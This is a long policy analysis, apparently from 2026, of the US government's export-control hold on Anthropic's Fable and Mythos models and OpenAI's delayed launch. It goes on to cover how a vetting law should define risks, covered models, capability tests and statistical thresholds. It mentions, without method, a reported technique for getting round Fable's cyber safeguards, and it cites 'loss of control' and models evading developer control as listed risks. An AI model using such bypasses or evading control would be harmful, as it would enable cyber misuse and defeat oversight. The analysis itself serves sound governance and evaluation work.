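On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals from using two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos open to the public. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

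The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thought it was probably the Export Administration Regulations (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). These regulations treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it. They also let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without the public consultation that new rules normally need. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

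Rozenshtein found the authority plausible for some uses and doubtful for others. It fits a model's weights best, but people who use Fable over the internet never receive the weights. A control on only the weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, possibly including some needed to fix the problem, but not ordinary customers. To cut off customers, the government had to treat either remote use or the model's dangerous answers as exports. Remote use of American software has not traditionally counted as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law was enough.

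The two sides disagree about what went wrong. Sacks, who had left the White House but publicly explained its position, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown a way around Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and supplied its computing power. Sacks said the failure was serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

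Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that night, said that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few simple, previously known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It also said that testers from the US government, AISI and private groups had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly unlocks a model's hacking skills. The statement did not mention a request to withdraw the model.

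Both accounts could be partly true. A technique that finds trivial flaws in a demonstration may find worse ones elsewhere, and a company with a new product on sale has an incentive to call a flaw narrow. But Anthropic's argument about consistency was strong. AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a rule that withdrew any model with a known bypass would remove all of them from the market. The government therefore needed to show that this failure was worse than those it tolerated in other models. It may have had evidence of this but did not publish any.

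Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it began that day with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

It is unclear who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as vetted by the government and says OpenAI acted under pressure. The government had little say over which companies got early access if OpenAI drew up the list and then informed officials. But if officials could remove names, they controlled access to the most capable new model on the market for nearly two weeks, with no published criteria.

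The framework the agencies finished in August left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that a voluntary scheme was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. That is true, but it means the government can delay a closed American model while comparable open ones remain free to download. Stratfor had warned in June that holds on American models could help Chinese competitors.

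In the October Lawfare article that called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system", Conner asked which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question had some practical importance by then, because Anthropic had kept a new Claude model out of British pre-release testing in September, though this does not show that the framework was the reason.

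### Whether this amounts to licensing

On the day of OpenAI's limited preview, Dean Ball wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation that the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases had confirmed his prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that it would create an involuntary preapproval regime. The Brennan Center (2026), a liberal legal institute, had already suggested that the "chaotic" Fable ban might be a preview of how the order would work. The Center for American Progress argues that several steps together created a licensing regime, though none did alone, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Conner wrote both that analysis and the Lawfare article, so they should count as one opinion. Still, Ball had worked for Trump and the Center for American Progress is a fierce critic of his, so the view is not confined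 to one party.

The government can reply that developers can stay out of the framework, that the order disclaims licensing and that OpenAI agreed to a request. A White House official has denied that the White House approves releases. BGR, which advises companies on dealing with Washington, called the voluntary framework a workable starting point but acknowledged that some would object to the 30 days. Olaizola Rosenblat, by contrast, complained that the order laid the groundwork for a good regulatory regime but failed to make it mandatory.

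Whether the framework is voluntary depends on what happens to a developer that refuses a government request. Sacks's version of the Fable dispute is the best evidence available, and it supports his critics more than Anthropic's version does. Sacks says officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and an order with legal penalties followed. If that is accurate, OpenAI had good reason two weeks later to treat a request as close to an instruction. If Anthropic never received a clear request, the June letter was a one-off intervention and is weaker evidence of how voluntary the framework is.

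Two cases are too few to establish a system. Anthropic's model was already public when the government acted, and the safeguard failure may have been unusual. A clearer test would come if a developer released a covered model without offering it for review. If the government then took no action against the developer, it would be fair to call the framework voluntary.

The word "licensing" also makes the arrangement sound fairer than it was, because an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, get a decision with reasons and appeal against it. In June, neither company had any published criteria to work from, and Anthropic says the letter it received did not explain the concern in detail. The government had much of a licensing authority's power but few of its duties. Rozenshtein concluded that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress must provide proper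 standards and a defined process. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law. Amodei had said so days before the letter arrived, and had also asked for protection against "political favoritism".

### Where discretion entered

Officials had discretion at most of the eight points where politics can enter vetting. But they named a specific risk, cyber misuse, and nobody accused Anthropic of anything vaguer. In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, the government resorted to citing a lack of trust.

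Their choice of model is harder to assess. Fable and Mythos were Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, and AISI's April test had shown how good an earlier version was at hacking, which justifies close attention. But according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so the plans may have changed or the reports may have been wrong. GPT-5.5, the model Anthropic named for comparison, was already on sale.

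The testing may also have been uneven. After months of attention, Mythos was the most closely watched model in the world, and outside partners were looking for faults in Fable. If nobody attacked GPT-5.5 as persistently, it would have looked safer than it was, even to honest officials.

No threshold was public when the Commerce Department acted. The 60-day period for setting one had begun only on 2 June, so the agencies may not have had even a secret one. The letter was probably based on someone's judgement that this particular failure was too dangerous, and politics can influence that kind of judgement without leaving evidence.

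A ban based on nationality fits the stated danger poorly. An American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign spy, and a foreign engineer at Anthropic might have been the person to repair it. The ban makes much more sense as a use of export law than as a response to a broken safeguard. OpenAI got a far milder remedy, but some of the difference has an innocent explanation. Officials can ask a company to delay a model's launch, but stopping one that millions of people already use requires the company to withdraw it, either voluntarily or under an order.

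### Security, retaliation or both

Several facts are better explained by a security motive than by a government grudge against Anthropic. The warning came from outside the government, and if Amazon was the source, it stood to lose money when Anthropic had to withdraw its two best models. The government left Anthropic's other models alone and let these two return in under three weeks. It also held back a new OpenAI model, though it had no similar quarrel with OpenAI.

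Other facts fit retaliation better. Hegseth celebrated the letter, writing of Anthropic's removal from the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". The year's only product recall affected the company that the president had publicly attacked in February. Lin ruled in August that the president and the defence secretary had already punished Anthropic for its speech, which makes suspicion more reasonable. But the ruling concerned different decisions, the letter came from the Commerce Department, and Hegseth's celebration does not show that he had any part in it.

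Much of the remaining evidence fits both explanations. Officials would act fast and keep the details secret whether they faced a dangerous leak or had a weak case. Sacks had reportedly objected to the stricter May draft, yet three weeks later he defended a far harsher measure. He may have seen something alarming or been willing to make an exception for one company. The government's talks with Anthropic about Mythos undermine the claim that the Pentagon feared sabotage, but they also suggest that by summer some officials valued the company and were treating the model's risks as a separate matter.

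On the public evidence, a real security concern probably prompted the June letter. The feud may also have made officials less patient with Anthropic than they would have been with another developer, though this is less certain.

Two kinds of undisclosed evidence could settle it, and the first is technical. A second qualified evaluator could take the report that worried the government and try the same tasks on Fable, GPT-5.5 and the best open models, with equal time and tools. If the other models did just as well, as Anthropic says, withdrawing Fable removed almost no danger. If Fable did far better, the government had a reason to act whatever its officials thought of the company. This test could show that the decision was wrong but not why officials made it, since they might have misread the evidence in good faith.

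The second kind of evidence is documentary. It includes the letter, any written request to fix the flaw, and Anthropic's answer. The date on which someone first proposed export controls would matter a great deal, because a proposal from before the safeguard report would suggest that officials had been looking for a pretext. So would messages from the Pentagon urging the Commerce Department to act, or a file showing that staff had found a similar failure in another company's model and let it pass. A record showing that officials applied the same test to several developers' models and that only Fable failed would be evidence against a pretext. The terms on which the models returned would also help explain the hold. If Anthropic repaired a specific weakness and testers confirmed the repair, the hold worked as a safety measure should. If Anthropic instead gave up something unrelated to the flaw,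 such as a position in its lawsuits, the security explanation would be very hard to defend.

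## Choosing which risks and which models are covered

When the Commerce Department acted in June 2026, no public rule stated which dangers could justify a hold or which models could be held. A vetting law has to define both, and its wording determines how much discretion officials will have.

### A closed list or an open formula

A drafter can list the risks that officials may consider, or give them a general phrase such as "national security" to interpret. A general phrase lets officials cover a new danger as soon as they notice it, but it also lets them treat a grievance as a security risk. The Pentagon, for example, treated even Anthropic's hostility in the press as a security matter.

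Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a list of four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and automated research. The last counts only where it could speed up or worsen the other three. An optional safeguard would stop an agency from favouring or penalising a developer for reasons unrelated to its model's test record or capabilities in these areas. Anthropic would be subject to the rule, so it has an interest in a short list.

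The US order is narrower still. Its text in the Federal Register makes coverage depend only on "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order doesn't define the phrase, and officials who wanted to read it broadly could cite the broader reference to "national security considerations" in the opening section.

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation", meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess these four and also look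 for others. That search includes risks to fundamental rights and "society as a whole", and the examples include false content, economic security and non-human welfare.

Few political complaints about a chatbot would fall outside that. The Code does require a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The developer also conducts the search for risks, which replaces some of the danger of political control with a danger of industry capture. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains that companies' own criteria still partly define even the word "frontier". But since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. An official who wanted to pressure a company could ask why it had left false content off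 its list of risks.

California's wording is the tightest. Its SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

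- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

An official would struggle to fit a contract dispute into that definition. But it may be too narrow, because a criminal who directs a model step by step through a cyberattack is arguably providing human oversight. That kind of misuse was a large part of the worry about Anthropic's Fable in June.

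Companies' policies give some evidence of which risks belong on a list. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 of them. Nearly all covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's covered manipulation. A government that starts with the risks most companies cover can answer the charge that it invented a risk to target a company it disfavours. The comparison is weaker evidence for leaving a risk out, since companies would rather not list dangers their own products are likely to pose.

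### Four ways to define a covered model

Lawmakers have chosen which models to cover by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), the developer's size, the model's measured capability, and case-by-case designation. Most rules combine at least two of these.

| Rule | Training compute | Developer's size | Other routes to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | None | Measured capability; designation by the Commission |
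| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | None |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | A capability threshold, possibly later |
| US order of June 2026 | None | None | Classified cyber benchmark; determination by the NSA director |

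The two state laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, so coverage burdens a company less than it would under a regime that can hold back a model's release.

**Training compute** is the simplest criterion, and a developer can usually work out in advance whether it will exceed the threshold. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) call it an excellent first filter because it correlates with capability and is hard to evade. But a drafter who knows roughly how much compute each company uses can set the threshold to cover one company and exempt another. Changing which compute counts is a less visible way to do the same. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If the legislature stopped counting the later work, a company that did most of its training at that stage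 could no longer be covered.

Compute thresholds also become outdated. Weil and colleagues point out that better algorithms, and training on a stronger model's outputs, can produce dangerous models below the threshold, while large models that have proved manageable remain above it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the EU threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, but the version of the law dated 27 July still set the threshold at 10^25.

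**Size thresholds** exempt companies that can't afford the paperwork, but which companies are exempt depends largely on what counts as revenue. California includes the gross revenue of all affiliates, so a small AI laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could count as large. Anthropic would count only revenue from AI, which leaves room for creative accounting, but its alternative test of research spending would cover a rich start-up that has nothing on sale yet. Inflation and market growth gradually bring more companies over a fixed threshold. Anthropic would adjust its revenue threshold for inflation.

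These thresholds can change a lot during drafting. In mid-2025 a California State Assembly committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare start-ups. The final law raised it to $500 million, which exempted developers between the two figures from the heavier duties. New York's original law set a threshold of $100 million in computing costs instead of revenue, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 replaced it with California's definition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports.

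A more serious weakness is that a company's income is weak evidence of how dangerous its model is. California's legislature conceded this in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Revenue is therefore a poor basis for deciding whose model the government may hold, although it is a sensible one for deciding who must file reports.

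**Measured capability** follows the danger most closely, but an official can still target one company by choosing the skill in which it leads. A threshold based only on hacking was likely to affect Anthropic early because its Mythos model had led AISI's April test. That isn't evidence of targeting, since the hacking skill was the danger. The AI Act's threshold is capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so it rises as those models improve, and a model could drop below it while remaining as dangerous as before. A fixed threshold avoids that but will eventually cover ordinary models. With either kind, a developer can't be sure before training whether its model will qualify, and the result also depends on how hard the evaluators test it.

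**Designation** never goes out of date, but it lets officials openly single out one company. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must apply the criteria in an annex to the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), which include benchmark results and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

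The European Commission's text of *Article 52* adds some protection. The Commission must publish a list of covered models, and a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold can argue that it is exceptionally harmless. But a developer whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons. By then, the developer of a frontier model may already have made most of its money from it. The US order has no comparable procedure and states that it creates no right enforceable against the government.

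Weil and colleagues suggest pairing compute with capability tests, which seems the best basis for vetting. Compute would determine which models go to the evaluators, and any further action would depend on the test results. As a backstop, officials could still designate capable models that used little compute, provided they published their reasons.

### How one number can pick out one company

The table below applies Anthropic's proposed thresholds to five invented developers, then changes one number at a time.

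| Developer | Training compute | AI revenue | Research spending | Covered? | Revenue threshold raised to $600 million | Compute threshold cut to 5 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 × 10^26 | $9 billion | $12 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Birch | 8 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $1.8 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar | 6 × 10^25 | $550 million | $700 million | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Dogwood | 3 × 10^25 | $80 million | $400 million | No | No | No |
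| Elm | 7 × 10^24 | $1.2 billion | $300 million | No | No | **Yes** |

Raising the revenue threshold by $100 million releases only Cedar, and halving the compute threshold adds only Elm, though neither amendment names a company. A minister with friends at Cedar could present the first as relief for small firms, and one who disliked Elm could justify the second by saying that algorithms had improved, and both explanations might be true. Changing a definition can also single out one company. If Dogwood belonged to a supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales, switching from AI revenue to group revenue, the measure California uses, would add only Dogwood.

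Drafters can usefully test any such line by asking whether they could justify it to someone who didn't know which companies it covers. The argument that companies below $600 million can't afford the tests might pass if an estimate of testing costs supported it, but the argument that Cedar is a national champion would fail.

The dispute over the EU threshold shows how the test applies when motives are mixed. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it, and rapid advances had made the old figure look outdated. Only the technical reason passes the test, so whether the new threshold passes depends on which reason produced it. An honest technical update would start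 from what models trained with 10^25 operations can now do, and would reach the same figure whether or not a European company was about to cross it.

A clever drafter can find a neutral reason for almost any threshold, particularly when there are so few frontier developers that everyone knows roughly where each one stands. It therefore helps to publish a table like the one above with the draft law, using real companies. In the example, any revenue threshold from $80 million to just under $550 million covers the same three developers. A threshold of $300 million would be safer than $500 million, because small changes to it would not alter which developers are covered. SB 53 offers further checks for revising its definitions: whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

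Exemptions should pass the same test. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts accredited universities in the state doing academic research, as well as one named research consortium, Empire AI. Naming the consortium is probably harmless, but a general exemption for non-commercial research consortia would have been easier to defend. Weil and colleagues suggest exempting open models and letting officials narrow the exemption only if they show that the models materially increase a specific risk and that lighter restrictions would not be enough.

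### Dangers that are not on the list

The main objection to a closed list is that it will miss new dangers. The US and Californian wording has gaps even on biology and hacking, which are well-known dangers, so drafters are likely to miss less familiar ones. Anthropic itself expects its four categories to need adjusting.

Legislators can reduce the problem by reviewing the list at fixed intervals, in public, and applying changes only to models that developers submit afterwards. Without that last condition, officials could add a risk to target a model they are already reviewing. Weil and colleagues also recommend that the law specify the evidence and public input reviewers must consider, and include a purpose clause that limits future changes. The clause might confine updates to the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named harm, so that nobody could extend a law on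 extreme risks to "mundane online chatbots".

California's annual review, due to start by 1 January 2027, is only a partial model. It covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not of catastrophic risk, and the state's Department of Technology can only make recommendations. New York's reviews start a year later, but the responsible office may recommend changes to any part of the law.

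This procedure could be dangerously slow in an emergency. If evaluators found that a model had an unlisted and deadly capability, adding it to the list would take four months, with 30 days' notice, 60 days for comments and 30 days to finish. In the meantime, the developer could release the model and rivals could submit similar ones under the old rules, and all of them would stay exempt after the list changed. Officials could ask the companies to wait, but the events of June showed how hard it is to keep such a request voluntary.

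A law could therefore allow temporary additions to the list. Officials would have to describe the capability and explain how it would cause harm, and the addition would apply to every model that had it, including those already on sale. The addition would lapse after 30 days unless it was confirmed through the ordinary procedure or a faster version of it. Officials would still have considerable leverage, but they could not use it against one company without also holding back any favoured company's model that had the same capability. Temporary additions would weaken neutrality, but less than an open formula applied to every release would.

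Even a well-drafted list fails if officials can hold a model under another law, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June. To make the list exclusive, Congress would have to bar agencies from using other laws to hold a model on grounds the list omits.

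## Writing the tests and the thresholds

A law can list cyberattacks as a risk without specifying how good at hacking a model must be before officials may act. Someone has to turn the listed risk into a test with a numerical threshold, which takes eight steps, from stating the threat to deciding what happens when the result is uncertain. If the standard leaves any step undecided, an official can decide it after seeing whose model is under review.

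### From a threat to a set of tasks

The first step is to state the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. "Criminals might use AI for hacking" is too vague to test. A testable threat would be five people with ordinary IT training, $10,000 and a month to spare using the model to shut down a hospital's network. Testers then know how skilled a user to imitate and how much computing power to allow. For inexperienced attackers, AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. If a standard doesn't specify the attacker, an official can assume a teenager when judging one company's model and a foreign intelligence service when judging another's.

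Estimating the probability of the threat is much harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best method. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the chance of each, but a general-purpose model can go wrong in too many ways for that. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers but doesn't define the term. Until the methods improve, whoever drafts a standard should at least publish the chain of events they assume, so that outsiders can challenge it.

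The next step is to name the capability that would make the attack possible. To shut down a hospital, the gang must get into the network, move from one machine to another, take control of the administrator's account and disable the backups. If it can buy access from other criminals, a model that finds ways in adds little, and the test should cover the later stages. AISI has found that scores vary greatly between kinds of hacking, so a low score in one kind does not show that a model is weak in the others. A standard that refers only to "cyber capabilities" therefore lets an official justify either holding or clearing the same model by choosing which scores to cite.

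Testers can't attack a real hospital, so they need substitute tasks, such as attacking 50 simulated networks. Many test designers choose their tasks casually. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports from that review that 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever tasks were to hand. *EvalSafetyGap* also points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of the ability it is supposed to measure. Having a second evaluator rerun a badly chosen test therefore won't correct the result.

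It also matters who writes the tasks. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. Using outside experts is sensible, but task writers may know which models do well at what, and they may do business with those models' developers. They should have to disclose such ties. The evaluator could further reduce the temptation to favour particular models by building a pool of several hundred tasks and drawing the 50 at random once a developer has submitted its model.

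### The elicitation budget and the scoring

The best public evidence on how elicitation changes a score comes from a joint exercise by nine members of an international network of government AI institutes. In the cybersecurity half, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave two unnamed models, E and F, two public sets of hacking challenges and varied one setting at a time. On the easier set, Model F solved 56.5% of the tasks with a plain prompt and 50.8% when the prompt added a worked example and told the model to reason step by step. With a threshold of 55%, the wording of the prompt would have decided whether Model F crossed it.

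An official could give every model identical settings and still favour a particular company. Temperature controls how varied a model's answers are, and Model E did best at 0.85 to 1.0 while Model F did best at 0.55. Removing the command-line tool also hurt Model E more than Model F. *Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends identical scoring for all models but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find the most a model can do. For vetting, equal treatment should mean equal effort. Each model would get the same staff hours, the same number of prompt variations and the same choice of tools, and the testers would keep whatever worked best for that model.

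A fixed cap on tokens soon becomes outdated. The models in the joint exercise gained almost nothing beyond a million tokens. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of the harder tasks it failed, but doubling its allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped. But Mythos was still improving at 100 million in AISI's April test. A standard could instead require testers to keep doubling the allowance until a doubling raises the score by less than two points, up to a cap that applies to every model.

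Testers also need separate sets of tasks for tuning prompts and for the final score, because scores on the tasks used for tuning will overstate what the model can do. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. A pool of 50 tasks would then leave 10 to 15 for the final score, and scoring a model on 50 tasks would require a pool of roughly 170 to 250.

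Officials have even more discretion in scoring. An official could truthfully report Mythos's ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack as a 30% success rate, as an average of 69% of the steps completed, or as a solved task, since the model succeeded at least once. In the joint exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks on some attempts but not others. Its score would therefore be 57 percentage points higher if one success counted as solving a task than if every attempt had to succeed.

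The stated threat should determine which rule to use. A gang that can try again without being noticed needs to succeed only once. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An attacker whose first mistake would raise the alarm needs a model that works reliably, so the average success rate is a better guide.

Evaluators often use another language model to grade long answers, so one company's product could be marking a rival's. The network recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that the graders in the joint exercise were least reliable in languages with little training data, such as Kiswahili. A standard should name the grader, set its maximum error rate, and require evaluators to hide from human markers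 which company's model produced an answer.

### The comparator

A new model adds danger only if it lets attackers do more than they already could. Suppose trials find that the hospital gang succeeds 10% of the time with web search, 30% with the best model on sale and 32% with the new model. The new model adds 22 percentage points over web search but only 2 over the best model on sale. A rule that holds back any model adding more than 5 points would therefore stop this one if the comparator is web search, but not if it is the best model on sale.

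Company policies mostly avoid comparing a model with its current rivals. In METR's compilation, OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's uses a baseline without generative AI. Under these fixed baselines, a capability counts as dangerous even if every competitor already sells it, which is reasonable for a company deciding which safeguards to build.

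A government can use a rule that ignores rival models to target one firm. If officials hold back the new model and leave its rival on sale, the gang's chance of success drops only from 32% to 30%, and the rival's developer gains the customers. Anthropic made essentially this complaint about the order against Fable in June.

The comparison also has to test both models under the same conditions. Testers often examine a new model without its safeguards. If they compare it with the public version of a rival, which has safeguards, the new model will look far more dangerous than it is. "Already available" needs a definition too. It should cover models that anyone can download, but not those that only trusted partners can use, because the gang can't get access to them.

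The main objection to using rival models as the comparator is that small increments add up. If each release adds 4 percentage points and the limit is 5, five releases will raise the gang's chance of success from 10% to 30% without triggering a hold. The rule also rewards recklessness, because once one company releases a dangerous model, the others can cite it to justify releasing theirs.

A standard can meet this objection by using both comparators. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a stated date, would show whether the total danger had passed the acceptable limit. If it had, the restriction would apply to every model above the limit, including those already on sale, so the last company to arrive would not bear the whole burden. Comparing a model with its current rivals would then show how much holding back that model alone would reduce the danger.

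This would sometimes force a government to restrict products that millions of people already use, which is much harder than delaying a launch. The government also can't recall an open model that people have downloaded. When such a model is as capable as the one under review, a hold adds little safety, and officials who still want one should have to explain in writing what it would accomplish.

### Where the number comes from

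A threshold of 50% needs justification. One way to provide it is an uplift study, in which people with ordinary IT training attack simulated hospital networks, some with web search and others with models of varying ability. If people succeed far more often once their model scores about 50% on the 50 tasks, the threshold has a basis that others can check. AISI uses human studies in roughly this way to learn what level of ability is worrying, then tracks that level with cheaper automated tests. Methods for such studies are still developing. On 24 November 2026, NIST asked for comments by 22 February on a draft announced in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

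Unless officials publish how they arrived at a 50% threshold, nobody can tell whether they chose it because of the danger or because one company's last model scored 48% and another's 52%. Thresholds in words are even easier to manipulate. Anthropic's threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make weapons, and OpenAI's is whether it gives "meaningful" assistance. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its policy as more flexible while the science is young. That flexibility may help a company's safety team, but in a vetting standard it would give officials back the discretion that the earlier steps removed.

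### When the result straddles the threshold

Suppose the model solves 27 of the 50 tasks, or 54%, against a threshold of 50%. The tasks are only a sample of the networks a gang might attack, so the model's true success rate could be higher or lower. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.54, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 40% to 67%. The threshold lies well inside it, so the data do not show which side the model is on. The classification therefore depends on the rule for handling uncertainty, and at least three such rules are defensible.

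| Rule | Tasks solved for the model to count as over the threshold | Result for 27 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Use the score alone | 25 or more | Over |
| Require the whole interval to be above 50% | 32 or more | Not over |
| Require any part of the interval to reach 50% | 19 or more | Over |

If the standard doesn't name a statistical method, an official can hold or clear any model that solves between 19 and 31 tasks and give a respectable statistical reason for either decision.

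Choosing between the rules is a value judgement about which mistake is worse. Holding a model only when the whole interval is above the threshold protects developers from false alarms but lets through some dangerous models. Holding it when any part of the interval reaches the threshold catches more dangerous models but causes more false alarms. That trade-off may be right for a capability that could start a pandemic. Whoever sets the acceptable level of risk should also choose the rule, before any model is submitted.

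Larger tests reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. A model that kept scoring 54% would need about 600 tasks before its whole interval was above 50%. An evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of showing that such a model was over the threshold would need about 1,200. A more practical standard might clear any model that solved 18 tasks or fewer, treat 32 or more as over the threshold, and give every model in between one further round of 150 new tasks, with the decision based on the combined score. There should be only one such round, because an official who can keep adding tasks can stop when the score is the one they want. Checking the results at five evenly spaced points, and stopping at the first alarm, raises a 5% false-alarm rate to about 14%.

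Even the interval around a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's February 2026 *New Report* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain, because another set of questions might have been harder or easier. Among the 22 models NIST analysed, some pairs differed significantly on the first measure but not on the second. An official could therefore choose the measure that made a gap between two companies look real, or the one that made it look like noise. Vetting should normally use the second, since criminals won't attack only the 50 networks in the test.

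AI researchers have been slow to adopt such habits. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that only 16% of the 445 benchmarks in the 2025 review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, covers those that test materials such as steel or drinking water. It requires a laboratory that declares whether a sample meets a specification to document its "decision rule", which states how it allows for measurement uncertainty, and to consider the risk of wrongly passing or failing the sample. A vetting law could require the same of AI evaluators.

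### Twenty tests and one alarm

Evaluators usually run more than one test. If they give a harmless model 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An official who wants to hold back the model can then cite a failed test and leave out the ones the model passed.

Selective publication can also make a dangerous model look safe. If each of 20 independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting the danger, there is a 99% chance that at least one will miss it. An official friendly to the developer could publish only that result.

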